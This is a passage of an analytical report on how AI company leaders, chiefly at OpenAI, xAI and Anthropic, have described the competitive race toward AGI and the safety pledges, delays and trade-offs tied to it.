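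Throughout this period, Musk also predicted that he would win. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Grok's 1481 ELO 'Not Bad For Now'* (2025) reported that in November 2025 he wrote that his Grok model should reach first place on a public leaderboard by January. When an X user claimed in March 2026 that xAI was seven months behind the leaders, Musk answered that it would catch up within the year and then go so far ahead that "you'll need the James Webb Space Telescope to see who is in second place", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI to Match Rivals This Year, Then Leap Light-Years Ahead, Says Musk*.

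In July, Musk launched Grok 4.5 as "an Opus-class model" that was faster and cheaper than Anthropic's Opus series, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). News followed the next day that he had conceded Anthropic was ahead, taking back his September 2025 remark, quoted by Zimmermann, that "winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic".

Musk kept making forecasts after he endorsed slower development on 12 September. Two days later he wrote that Grok 4.9 might equal the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Grok 5 might surpass everything and would be AGI, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). On 10 November he admitted that Grok 4.8, then unreleased, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) adds that he expected Grok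 5 to overtake Opus 5.5 within months. The reports of these posts mention no danger in reaching AGI first.

### Where racing sounds like ambition

The executives made these admissions easily because their listeners took them for ambition. Brin was addressing engineers he wanted to work harder. Zuckerberg was explaining an enormous budget and describing an attractive place to work. Since June 2026, Musk's audience has also included the shareholders of a listed company. Nadella fits this explanation less well because he was talking to a journalist, but it was launch day and the public enjoyed the spectacle.

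Whether executives say openly that they are racing may depend as much on their position in the race as on their audience. Microsoft was far behind Google in search in 2023. Zuckerberg said Meta was off course, and Musk has conceded that he is behind. Siegler and many others judged that ChatGPT had caught Google unprepared. Google was trying to recover, and by August 2026 Siegler thought it had fallen behind again. A company that is behind promises a comeback when it announces a race, while a leader that does so invites questions about what it is doing to stay in front. These are only a few cases, which journalists picked up because they were quotable, so they suggest a pattern at best.

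The chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have said they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier. Siegler points out that each company is a large investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic. They stand to gain whichever is ahead, so they have less reason to boast about catching up.

Musk has spoken openly about catastrophe while raising money, so the need for money doesn't by itself explain why other executives keep quiet about it. In October 2024 he told an investment conference in Riyadh that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI going bad. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) noted in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* that he was raising billions of dollars for xAI at the time. An investor can see that warning as a reason to fund someone who takes the danger seriously. Musk would have had a harder time raising the money if he had said that the danger grows with every company that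 joins the race.

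## OpenAI and Sam Altman, 2015 to May 2026

In April 2018 OpenAI publicly described a race between AI developers as a danger and promised to drop out under certain conditions. By then it had been competing with Google for more than two years. Altman and Musk had helped start the company so that Google would not be the first to build very powerful AI, and much of what Altman has since said about competitors is about staying ahead of them.

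### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and wrote that, if so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the field's top 50 researchers, pay them like start-up employees and hold the technology for the world through a non-profit. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

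That same year Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as Pillay notes. But the danger he described to Musk was that Google might win, and he did not ask whether a new competitor would make Google move faster.

In June 2015 the two men were also discussing a public letter about regulation. Altman advised waiting until the competing laboratory was under way. He wrote that he could then release the letter with some thoughts on what constraints the world needed "now that we are doing this".

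Greg Brockman, another co-founder, hoped OpenAI could enter the field "as a neutral group" and shift the conversation towards humanity winning instead of any one company. But OpenAI was already competing with DeepMind for staff on the day it launched, 11 December 2015, when Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined. Altman asked to raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. Two months later Musk wrote that without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind". By July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led the research, was listing an "overwhelming hardware advantage" among the things the company needed.

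The founders also feared what a winner might do with the technology. In September 2017 Sutskever wrote, on behalf of himself and Brockman, that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create one, but told him that the control he was demanding over OpenAI would let him become a dictator too.

Testimony at the 2026 trial supports this picture. Musk said that in 2015 Google had the money, the computers and the talent, and that "There was no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that Altman testified he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead. Competition also affected the company's legal form. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) recounts that the founders, Musk included, decided they needed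 a for-profit arm to attract talent and raise enough money to build competitive AI. They reached that conclusion within two years of setting out to offer an alternative to profit-driven companies.

Both men testified about events a decade old, in a case where each had a great deal to lose. The emails are better evidence because their writers did not know what would happen later, although each side had reason to publish the ones that helped it.

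In one of these emails, Brockman described the danger of racing more bluntly than OpenAI had in anything it had published. On 31 January 2018 Musk warned his co-founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that evening, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and said OpenAI should tell people that it was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race".

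Brockman put this under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called the company's "biggest tool". In the same email he asked for custom chips, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017. He may well have believed what he wrote about the race, but he also saw that saying it would help OpenAI compete.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter that April, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said it was concerned that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company would "stop competing with and start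 assisting this project".

Here OpenAI explicitly describes the danger of a race with any developer near the goal. It includes itself in that race, since the remedy is for OpenAI to withdraw. The promise goes further than a conditional slowdown in one respect, because it does not depend on anyone else slowing down. In Gan's model, a race between two companies is less dangerous than one among three, so a company that kept such a promise could reduce the danger.

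*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) treats the clause as OpenAI's own recognition that competition can cause a race to the bottom. People inside the company understood the theory well. Felstead quotes a 2019 paper in which Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, and her colleagues called the race to the bottom a collective action problem, which they described in much the same terms as the prisoner's dilemma.

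OpenAI described the worry much more clearly than the trigger. It said it would settle the details "in case-by-case agreements" and gave only a typical condition, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Nobody knows how to measure such a chance. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the other project was value-aligned, and it would have to admit that it was behind. If two companies each thought they were the more careful one, both could make this promise in good faith and keep racing.

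The Charter also gave OpenAI a reason to stay ahead of other developers, and while it was ahead it would never meet the condition for stepping aside. The Charter said that to be effective, OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy for safety and good policy would not be enough.

### Whether the promise still stands

OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the clause, and the Charter was still on its website in June 2026. There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the clause.

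Amodei, then at OpenAI, thought the company had gutted the promise as early as 2019, while it was negotiating an investment from Microsoft. The New Yorker reported this in an April 2026 profile of Altman, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to keep the clause, and Altman agreed to it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. According to the profile, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made a colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman does not remember this.

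Amodei is not a neutral witness, because he now runs OpenAI's closest rival. A veto on mergers would not have prevented OpenAI from ending its own project or lending researchers to another one, but it would have let an investor block a merger, the most complete form of assistance.

OpenAI came nearest to such a merger in November 2023, after its board fired Altman. Directors spoke briefly with Amodei about combining the two companies under his leadership, according to *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report published by Daily Sabah. A former executive testified that the board considered the idea "extremely briefly". The report describes a board looking for options in a crisis and does not mention the Charter. Many employees were furious when they heard of the proposal, which suggests that the clause would be hard to carry out even if OpenAI's leaders wanted to do so.

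In June 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started". The New Yorker described this as arguably the point at which the Charter called for OpenAI to stop competing and start cooperating. But however close AGI was, the Charter required OpenAI to stop only if a project it judged safe was likely to build AGI first.

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles*, a new statement of its aims. In it, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". He promises to be transparent about when and why the company's principles change, but does not mention the pledge to stop competing. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer project. That is a fair reading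 of the company's priorities, though the pledge was still on its website two months later.

The new wording is broader, since OpenAI could cooperate with others without first conceding that the others were ahead. It also makes cooperation easier to postpone. The Charter at least gave odds and a number of years, while the 2026 principles do not specify what would begin one of these periods or who would decide.

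### From ChatGPT to "code red"

OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the product that made it famous, in reaction to a competitor. In early 2022 Anthropic trained a first version of its chatbot Claude and held it back for safety research. OpenAI was working on similar tools, and its officials had considered launching one alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022 Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and ordered staff to release a chatbot as quickly as possible, according to four people who spoke to Reuters. One of them recalled that the staff suddenly had to "ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

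The sources are anonymous, and the report does not say that anyone skipped a safety test. It still shows that a rumour about Anthropic's work was enough to make OpenAI bring its launch forward by months, even though Anthropic had chosen to wait.

A few weeks earlier, on 1 October 2022, Altman had told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, "before Stability or someone else does". He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public in the Musk case, and Willison (2026) reproduced it. Discouraging competitors could make AI safer if more competitors mean more danger, but Altman proposed to do it by releasing a model sooner, which would have protected OpenAI's lead whether or not it protected anyone else.

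His public message was different in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's launch. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman argued that a slower transition to AGI would be easier to make safe and that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures. He wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point have to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. He cited the Charter clause as one way OpenAI had arranged its incentives. Another was a cap on shareholders' returns, so that the company would not be tempted to "capture value without bound" and release something catastrophically dangerous.

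This essay also names the race and contains the main idea that other executives endorsed in 2026. The clause, one of the two safeguards, has never been used. The other safeguard, the cap, ended in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit business and its non-profit foundation kept a 26% stake, as Mowshowitz recounts.

Testifying to the Senate in May 2023, Altman proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke a licence. Licensing would bind OpenAI and its rivals alike, so it could reduce the advantage of being reckless, but he justified it mainly by what powerful models might do, whoever built them. OpenAI later lobbied against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have set safety standards for frontier companies, as Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recounts. At a Senate hearing in May 2025 about winning the AI race, Altman said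 that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", and he spoke of China as the competitor.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that could reason through problems about as well as OpenAI's best public one. Altman praised it on X, said it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor", and added that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He meant this as good sportsmanship, and customers had good reason to like it. He was also describing how a race speeds up, with one company releasing a good model and another bringing its own forward in response.

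By late 2025 OpenAI was defending its lead. According to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Orders 'Code Red' at OpenAI*, Altman declared a "code red" in an internal memo after Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had overtaken GPT-5 on important benchmarks. He told staff to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and he paused plans for advertising and AI agents to free people for this. Such an emergency need not harm safety, since reliability was one of its goals and the paused projects were commercial. But the memo shows that a rival's test scores could redirect the whole company within days or weeks.

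### Anthropic, Musk and Google

Altman's remarks about competitors became more personal as they caught up with OpenAI. In February 2026, Anthropic ran Super Bowl ads that mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) described headlines such as "Betrayal" and "Deception" and the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude". Altman called the ads "clearly dishonest", according to eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*.

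Three days before the game, Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model, and OpenAI answered with GPT-5.3-Codex less than an hour later. Tech Brew (2026) noted that OpenAI boasted that its model had "basically coded itself", as Anthropic had boasted of another product weeks before. Both companies were advertising a step towards recursive self-improvement as a reason to buy their products. At a summit in India that month, the prime minister asked the executives on stage to join hands, and Altman and Amodei, standing next to each other, refused.

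OpenAI made the same contrast in more detail to its staff and investors. In April its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told employees that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and a belief that a small elite should control AI. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected that caricaturing Anthropic "encourages tribalism at a time when safety cooperation is urgently needed". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company also told investors it had outpaced Anthropic by adding computing capacity "rapidly and consistently". OpenAI told them this just after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

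Altman has accused Musk of using safety and principle as cover for competition. When Musk offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI in 2025, Altman suggested that Musk was trying to slow down a competitor, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). On the witness stand, Altman said that Musk had tried to kill OpenAI, started xAI and tried to poach OpenAI's staff. These complaints may be accurate. They also show why people distrust calls to slow down, since a rival's request for restraint can look like an attempt to catch up.

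Altman has been kinder about Google. Frontier Voices' *Competition*, a digest of executives' statements, quotes him calling DeepMind's recovery after the launch of ChatGPT "quite impressive" and crediting the company with starting serious work on AI before anyone else in the modern era. Eleven years earlier, he had wanted to prevent Google, which owns DeepMind, from building advanced AI first.

Altman was most reflective about the contest in April 2026, after a man threw a petrol bomb at his house. The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* reports that he wrote a blog post admitting past mistakes and comparing the industry's power struggles to the "ring of power". Desmarais quotes him as writing that AGI "makes people do crazy things", and he proposed sharing the technology widely so that no one had the ring. Altman treated the struggle itself as a problem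 and did not exempt OpenAI. But the harm he described mainly concerned power, and sharing the technology would not stop companies from cutting safety work to reach the market first.

### How the statements compare

The table lists the answers to the five questions for each statement. The email to Musk and the "code red" memo were not public, so neither could count as naming the race.

| Statement | Rival | Is the race a danger? | Includes OpenAI? | Remedy | Condition for OpenAI to act |
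|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to Musk, 2015 (private) | Google | No, Google's winning is | No | Found a rival laboratory | None |
| Charter, 2018 | Any project near AGI | Yes | Yes | Stop competing and assist | A safe project is about to get there first |
| *Planning for AGI and beyond*, 2023 | Other AGI developers | Yes | Yes | Slow down together at critical junctures | Others coordinate |
| Senate testimony, 2023 | None in particular | Not the main concern | Yes, as a licence holder | Licensing agency | Congress passes a law |
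| Post on DeepSeek, January 2025 | DeepSeek | No | Only as a competitor | None; earlier releases | None |
| Senate testimony, May 2025 | China | Losing it is | No | Avoid approval before release | None |
| "Code red", late 2025 (internal) | Google and Anthropic | Only to OpenAI's position | Only as a competitor | Improve ChatGPT faster | None |
| Remarks on Musk and Anthropic, 2025–26 | Musk and Anthropic | No, the rival's conduct is the complaint | No | None | None |
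| "Ring of power" post, April 2026 | Anyone seeking control of AGI | Yes, as a struggle for power | Yes | Share AI widely | None |
| *Our principles*, April 2026 | Other AGI developers | Not stated | Yes | Collaborate before proceeding | Unspecified periods of need |

OpenAI seems to have fallen less far from its early ideals than its public documents suggest. The Charter and the 2023 essay name the race as a risk, while from 2025 Altman mostly treated competitors as a spur or as people with bad motives. But the founders' private emails show that in 2015 and 2016 they already saw DeepMind as both a reason to hurry and a threat to the world, and were bidding for its recruits before they had produced any research.

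OpenAI's attitude changed less than the sacrifice required to keep its promise to step aside and help a winning rival. In 2018 it was a small non-profit that its own co-founder thought was doomed to lose, so it gave up little by making the offer. By 2026 it had investors and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and stepping aside would have meant abandoning a company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars. Its safety policy now also allows it to relax a safeguard because of a rival's behaviour.

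### OpenAI's case for gradual release

Altman answers the charge that all these releases are reckless by defending what OpenAI calls iterative deployment. In *Our principles* he argues that society "needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability", understand it and adapt, and that this takes time. A company that developed AI in secret and then released something very powerful would give nobody a chance to prepare. Frequent releases let people discover misuse while models are still fairly weak. They also let defenders use models to repair important software as the models become better at hacking.

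Altman traces the strategy to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI hesitated to release in full in 2019 because it feared the consequences. He now calls that worry "misplaced" and says it led the company to one of its most important discoveries. The 2023 essay also argues for staying at the frontier, saying that OpenAI's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models.

The argument is a strong one against secrecy but has little bearing on speed. Ten small releases in a year take society as far as one large release at the end of it, so people get warnings along the way but no more time overall. If competitors lead a company to release sooner, the intervals in which society is supposed to adapt get shorter. Releases also prompt other releases, as ChatGPT's did when it upset the plans of much larger companies.

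Like Zuckerberg's plan, gradual release offers little protection against a harm that nobody can correct afterwards. Altman writes that OpenAI also needs to make safe systems and continue its technical work on alignment, which is research on how to make AI do what people intend.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI does hold models back. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee of its board, testified at the Musk trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, accepts this as limited evidence that the non-profit is trying to do its job. The committee can also require the company to halt a release, but it has power only over OpenAI's models, so a delay may give Google or Anthropic time to get ahead.

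## Anthropic and Dario Amodei: joining the race in order to change it

The former OpenAI researchers who founded Anthropic believed that one more competitor, if careful enough, would make the whole industry safer. Dario Amodei has defended that belief ever since. In November 2026 he also acknowledged the strategy's main drawback, that a company at the front speeds up everyone else.

### The founding argument

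Amodei laid out the reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the sequel to his September essay calling for slower development. It has four steps:

1. Many organisations can build powerful AI, so one company's decision to stay out would not prevent it.
2. The danger depends on developers' choices, such as how they train and test a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.
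3. A company that makes these choices well can get others to make them too.
4. The world is therefore safer with such a company than without it.

Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If the chance were fixed, a company could not make disaster less likely by being careful.

Musk relied on something like the first step when he founded xAI. Anthropic's case is different because it depends on the company's example changing how others behave. Even if that happens, the conclusion follows only if this good influence outweighs the pressure that a new competitor puts on the existing ones.

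The founders also had a more personal reason. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025 (transcript: *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), Amodei said they had found that AI models improve predictably with more data and computing power. He said they concluded that the technology would matter enormously and that OpenAI's leaders were not taking this seriously enough. iFeng's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a report by The Information, adds that he had long feared Altman and OpenAI would control the most powerful AI. Some people at Anthropic joked that he had a syndrome named after Altman. OpenAI's founders had a similar fear about Google in 2015.

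Amodei denies that his strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. But he writes in the same essay that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, so he does want the careful developers to beat China.

### How a race to the top should work

Amodei expects Anthropic to influence its rivals in several ways. It publishes safety research they can use and analyses of risk that help the public oversee the industry. He explains a further method, recruitment, in the most detail.

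Many of Anthropic's hires have other offers, and some choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, which Amodei calls X. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in X once a few candidates have said this. He sees a similar effect at times with customers and the media, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

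The idea is to use one kind of competition to counter another. In the two-company game described earlier, with a catastrophe counted as a loss of 200, being careful would be the best choice for both companies if a reputation for care attracted recruits worth more than 30.

Some evidence suggests that safety attracts staff. Huxiu's *Anthropic：嘴上安全，心里生意？* (2026) counts 44 people who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and nine who went the other way. When Meta was making enormous offers to researchers, Anthropic lost only two. These figures do not show why people moved. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $60 billion by September 2026, and a job at a company growing that fast is attractive for reasons other than safety.

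It is harder to tell whether rivals then copy the practice. Amodei gives no example of X in the essay, and he is the only witness to these conversations. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism, but he worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates may praise X to get the job, because they know Anthropic wants people who fit its culture. Other companies would then overestimate how much X matters to recruits.

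Amodei's best example of copying is the responsible scaling policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. He told CFR that Anthropic was the first company to publish one and that the others followed within months, though he acknowledged that Anthropic sometimes follows them. Even CA23, a severe critic of the company, thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices (*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, 2026).

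But *Two Anthropics* suggests that large labs may instead have developed similar policies on their own because they faced similar pressure from regulators. The timing fits Amodei's account but doesn't rule this out. A better test would be a practice that matters to recruits but not to regulators. If rivals adopted it soon after losing candidates over it, regulatory pressure could not be the reason.

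Competing for recruits is also a poor way to get other companies to slow down. Many researchers want to work on the best models with the most computing power, which is what Zuckerberg offered them at Meta. A company that slowed down for safety might lose some of these researchers even if it gained other recruits.

### What Amodei said about rivalry up to June 2026

At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei came close to naming the race as a risk. He said that Anthropic had delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic was unsure how safe the model was and whether the company wanted to "kick off a race". He treated a race as something to avoid and Anthropic as a company that might cause one, but he told the story as proof of the company's good character and did not warn about the race then under way.

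The delay did not prevent a race, since rumours of the unreleased Claude reportedly led Altman to rush out ChatGPT. This supports the founders' belief that someone else would go ahead if they held back. It also suggests that Anthropic sped up OpenAI merely by preparing a product.

Later in the same talk, Amodei was asked about working with China on AI. He replied that among companies in the United States and its allies, "you can imagine passing laws that create some restraint". He found it hard to imagine two rival countries slowing down much. So he already thought that law could restrain the race at home. Yet the plan he had just proposed to the Trump administration contained no such law. It had six parts:

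- export controls on chips
- government testing of models for national security risks
- help against industrial espionage
- faster approval of medical treatments
- more energy for data centres
- better tracking of AI's economic effects

When Amodei talked about competition as a business matter, he usually presented it as a test of Anthropic's discipline. In 2025 he mocked the scale of rivals' spending on data centres, which he saw as a financial danger. Fortune quotes him asking, "Can you buy so many data centers that you over-leverage yourself?" and adding that some people were trying.

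By February 2026 Amodei was saying of his own company that "the pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible," in an interview quoted by Fortune (2026). Anthropic had just raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, so it was not close to collapse. But he was also trying to sustain tenfold revenue growth, and a company that plans on such growth cannot easily pause.

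Amodei's answer to this pressure was to choose a business model that doesn't conflict with the company's values. According to TechRadar, he told Bloomberg in a 2026 interview that a company whose business conflicts with its values will either betray them or become irrelevant. Anthropic gets about 80% of its revenue from business contracts, according to Huxiu, and has refused to put advertising in Claude, so it has less reason to keep users hooked. But this does little to reduce the pressure to move fast, since businesses also want the most capable model and can switch to a rival's.

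*The Adolescence of Technology*, the long essay Amodei published in January 2026, contains his frankest remarks on the subject before the summer. After a passage on authoritarian governments, he wrote that it was "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of an AI company, but that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him going on to mention the large data centres that such companies control. He plainly included Anthropic. But this warning was about the power a company might hold, which could be dangerous even if the company had no competitors.

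He also wrote about the race. Quartz summarised his thesis as saying that the prize is so glittering that "nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down". If that summary is right, he had named the race well before September, and his thesis applied to him too, since he was inside it. He did not make the race one of the essay's five categories of risk or propose slowing down. He recommended voluntary action by companies and limited rules, with stronger ones if the evidence of danger grew. He also reported that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and substantially speeding up its work on the next models.

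In June 2026, Amodei called for stronger rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared advanced AI models to aircraft and proposed that outside experts test every model above a certain computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. He added that AI would soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

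Amodei did not list rivalry among American companies as a danger in this essay. He worried instead about autocracies and wanted democracies to form a coalition against them. Even so, compulsory testing is a sensible remedy for a race to the bottom, because a company that tests thoroughly would no longer lose ground to one that doesn't. Testing would not limit how fast companies improve their models between tests. Amodei thought more aggressive measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon" but advised against getting ahead of the evidence, and three months later he called for pacing.

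The company's policy statements also left out competition between AI companies. In a 2026 paper on AI leadership, Anthropic hoped that democracies would build a commanding lead by 2028 and so avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race" with China's Communist Party. If a close race is destabilising because neither side can risk pausing, then the close race between Anthropic and OpenAI is destabilising too.

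### A week's delay: Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Competitive pressure affected one of Anthropic's decisions in mid-February 2025. The company was days away from releasing its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model when senior members of its safety team messaged Amodei because they feared that, without the right safeguards, it could help someone create bioweapons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (May 2025). Competitors were rushing out their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion.

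Anthropic looked for the dangerous capabilities described in its scaling policy. All its models so far had been at the policy's level 2 or below, so any instructions they gave for a biological weapon were unreliable or no more detailed than what a search engine would find. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge build one. If Claude 3.7 had reached level 3, Anthropic would have had to strengthen its safeguards. Until those were ready, it would have had to weaken the model, block some of its answers or not release it.

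The team that tests models for such dangers was at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California. It worked in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts, and Amodei joined by video. The team offered to go without sleep and finish within 72 hours so that Anthropic could release the model on time. Amodei told Bloomberg Businessweek that he replied, "If you do that, you will not do a good job." The tests took almost a week and showed that the model was less dangerous than the team had feared. Anthropic released it slightly late.

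Amodei deserves some credit for turning down an offer that most chief executives would have welcomed. The offer is also revealing, because safety staff had raised the alarm and then volunteered to work through the night to protect the release date.

The episode was still a mild test. The full investigation took only a few days longer than the rushed one would have, yet Amodei called the delay "painful". Because the result was reassuring, he never had to decide whether to withhold an important model during a funding round. The account also comes largely from him.

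Amodei admitted in the same interview that "you can't really fight the market head-on", and said he hoped to lead the industry by example instead. The writer Matthew Yglesias, whom Amodei has consulted about his essays, believed Anthropic was acting in good faith but doubted this changed its situation. "If you're racing, it's hard to be safe," he told Bloomberg Businessweek.

### The cost of being in front

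In November 2026 Amodei wrote that his strategy has "a real tension". He argued that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which can pull others up with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He said Anthropic had tried for six years to manage this tension, imperfectly and with many mistakes.

This concession is important because it means that Anthropic's way of trying to do good also does harm. A better model attracts more customers and recruits and makes rivals pay attention to Anthropic's safety practices, but it also gives those rivals a reason to release something better quickly.

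As a rough estimate, a third company joining a two-company race in Gan's model would have to get all three companies to do about five times as much safety work just to offset the effect of its own arrival.

That comparison is unfair to Anthropic in one respect, because the companies in the model are all equally careful. It also assumes that no other company would have taken the third place. If a less careful one would have, as the founders believed, Anthropic added little to the race and may have improved it. Nobody can check what would have happened without Anthropic, although it began with several of the people who knew best how to build large language models.

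Amodei wrote in a footnote that the strategy still works "to some extent" for a company that isn't leading. A month earlier, the advocate Nathan Calvin had criticised Anthropic for commenting that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this and two other matters better. The footnote weakens the case for being first. Mowshowitz argued that if a company can influence others from second place, or from a tie for first, it can get much of the benefit with less of the acceleration. He also thinks the safety standards at the "top" of this race are woefully inadequate, so in his view Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence in exchange for improvements that will not be enough.

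### What Anthropic says it gave up

Amodei has replied to such criticism that Anthropic has repeatedly sacrificed revenue or parts of its lead for its mission. He made this case most fully on 21 October 2026, in an answer to Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had been criticising Anthropic over a leaked draft of an AI safety bill. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei listed nine decisions that had hurt the company commercially.

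Anthropic probably gave up the most ground to competitors by delaying Mythos. It had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, but gave only a small group of partners in cyber defence access to them until June, when it had stronger safeguards. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote. The four-month delay was far longer than the one to Claude 3.7, and it gave defenders time to prepare before comparable models spread. By October, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

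Anthropic kept first place despite the sacrifice. Musk wrote in July that no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's. The sacrifice may not have slowed AI development, because a company that keeps a model from customers can still use it in its own research, and its rivals can use the time to catch up.

Anthropic's other sacrifices mostly concern revenue. It refused to sell to companies under Chinese control. According to Huxiu, it also lost a $200 million Pentagon contract because it wanted a written promise that Claude would not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The contract was worth only about 2% of the company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. The Pentagon's threat to list Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was more serious, because it could have driven away other customers.

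Amodei's remarks about biological safeguards fit poorly with his theory of a race to the top, in which rivals copy a company's safety practices. He said that Anthropic's filters are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this against the company when competing for customers. This is good evidence that the filters cost Anthropic business. It is also evidence that some rivals exploit a costly safety practice instead of copying it.

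Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) sets out Calvin's own list of nine items, four of which concern speed. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips and made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power. It was using large amounts of computing power to accelerate AI research, and Claude was leading 26% of its AI development tasks. Calvin also pointed out that the company had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it could not show a model was safe enough.

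Amodei answered that the four items about speed were ordinary business and came before his call for pacing. He defended the changed safety policy as necessary flexibility. But such ordinary business is how a leading company accelerates the field, even though a company at the frontier does need chips and computing power and Anthropic had not yet asked anyone to slow down. Before September, the sacrifices on Amodei's list mostly limited what Anthropic sold, to whom and when, while the investments on Calvin's list let it build the next model faster.

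Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's sacrifices were real and substantial, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced its decisions in several cases, in ways the public could not always see. Outsiders therefore cannot measure the company's commitment just by adding up its sacrifices. Some people inside the company also had doubts. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said of it and OpenAI that "Neither company is acting responsibly", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

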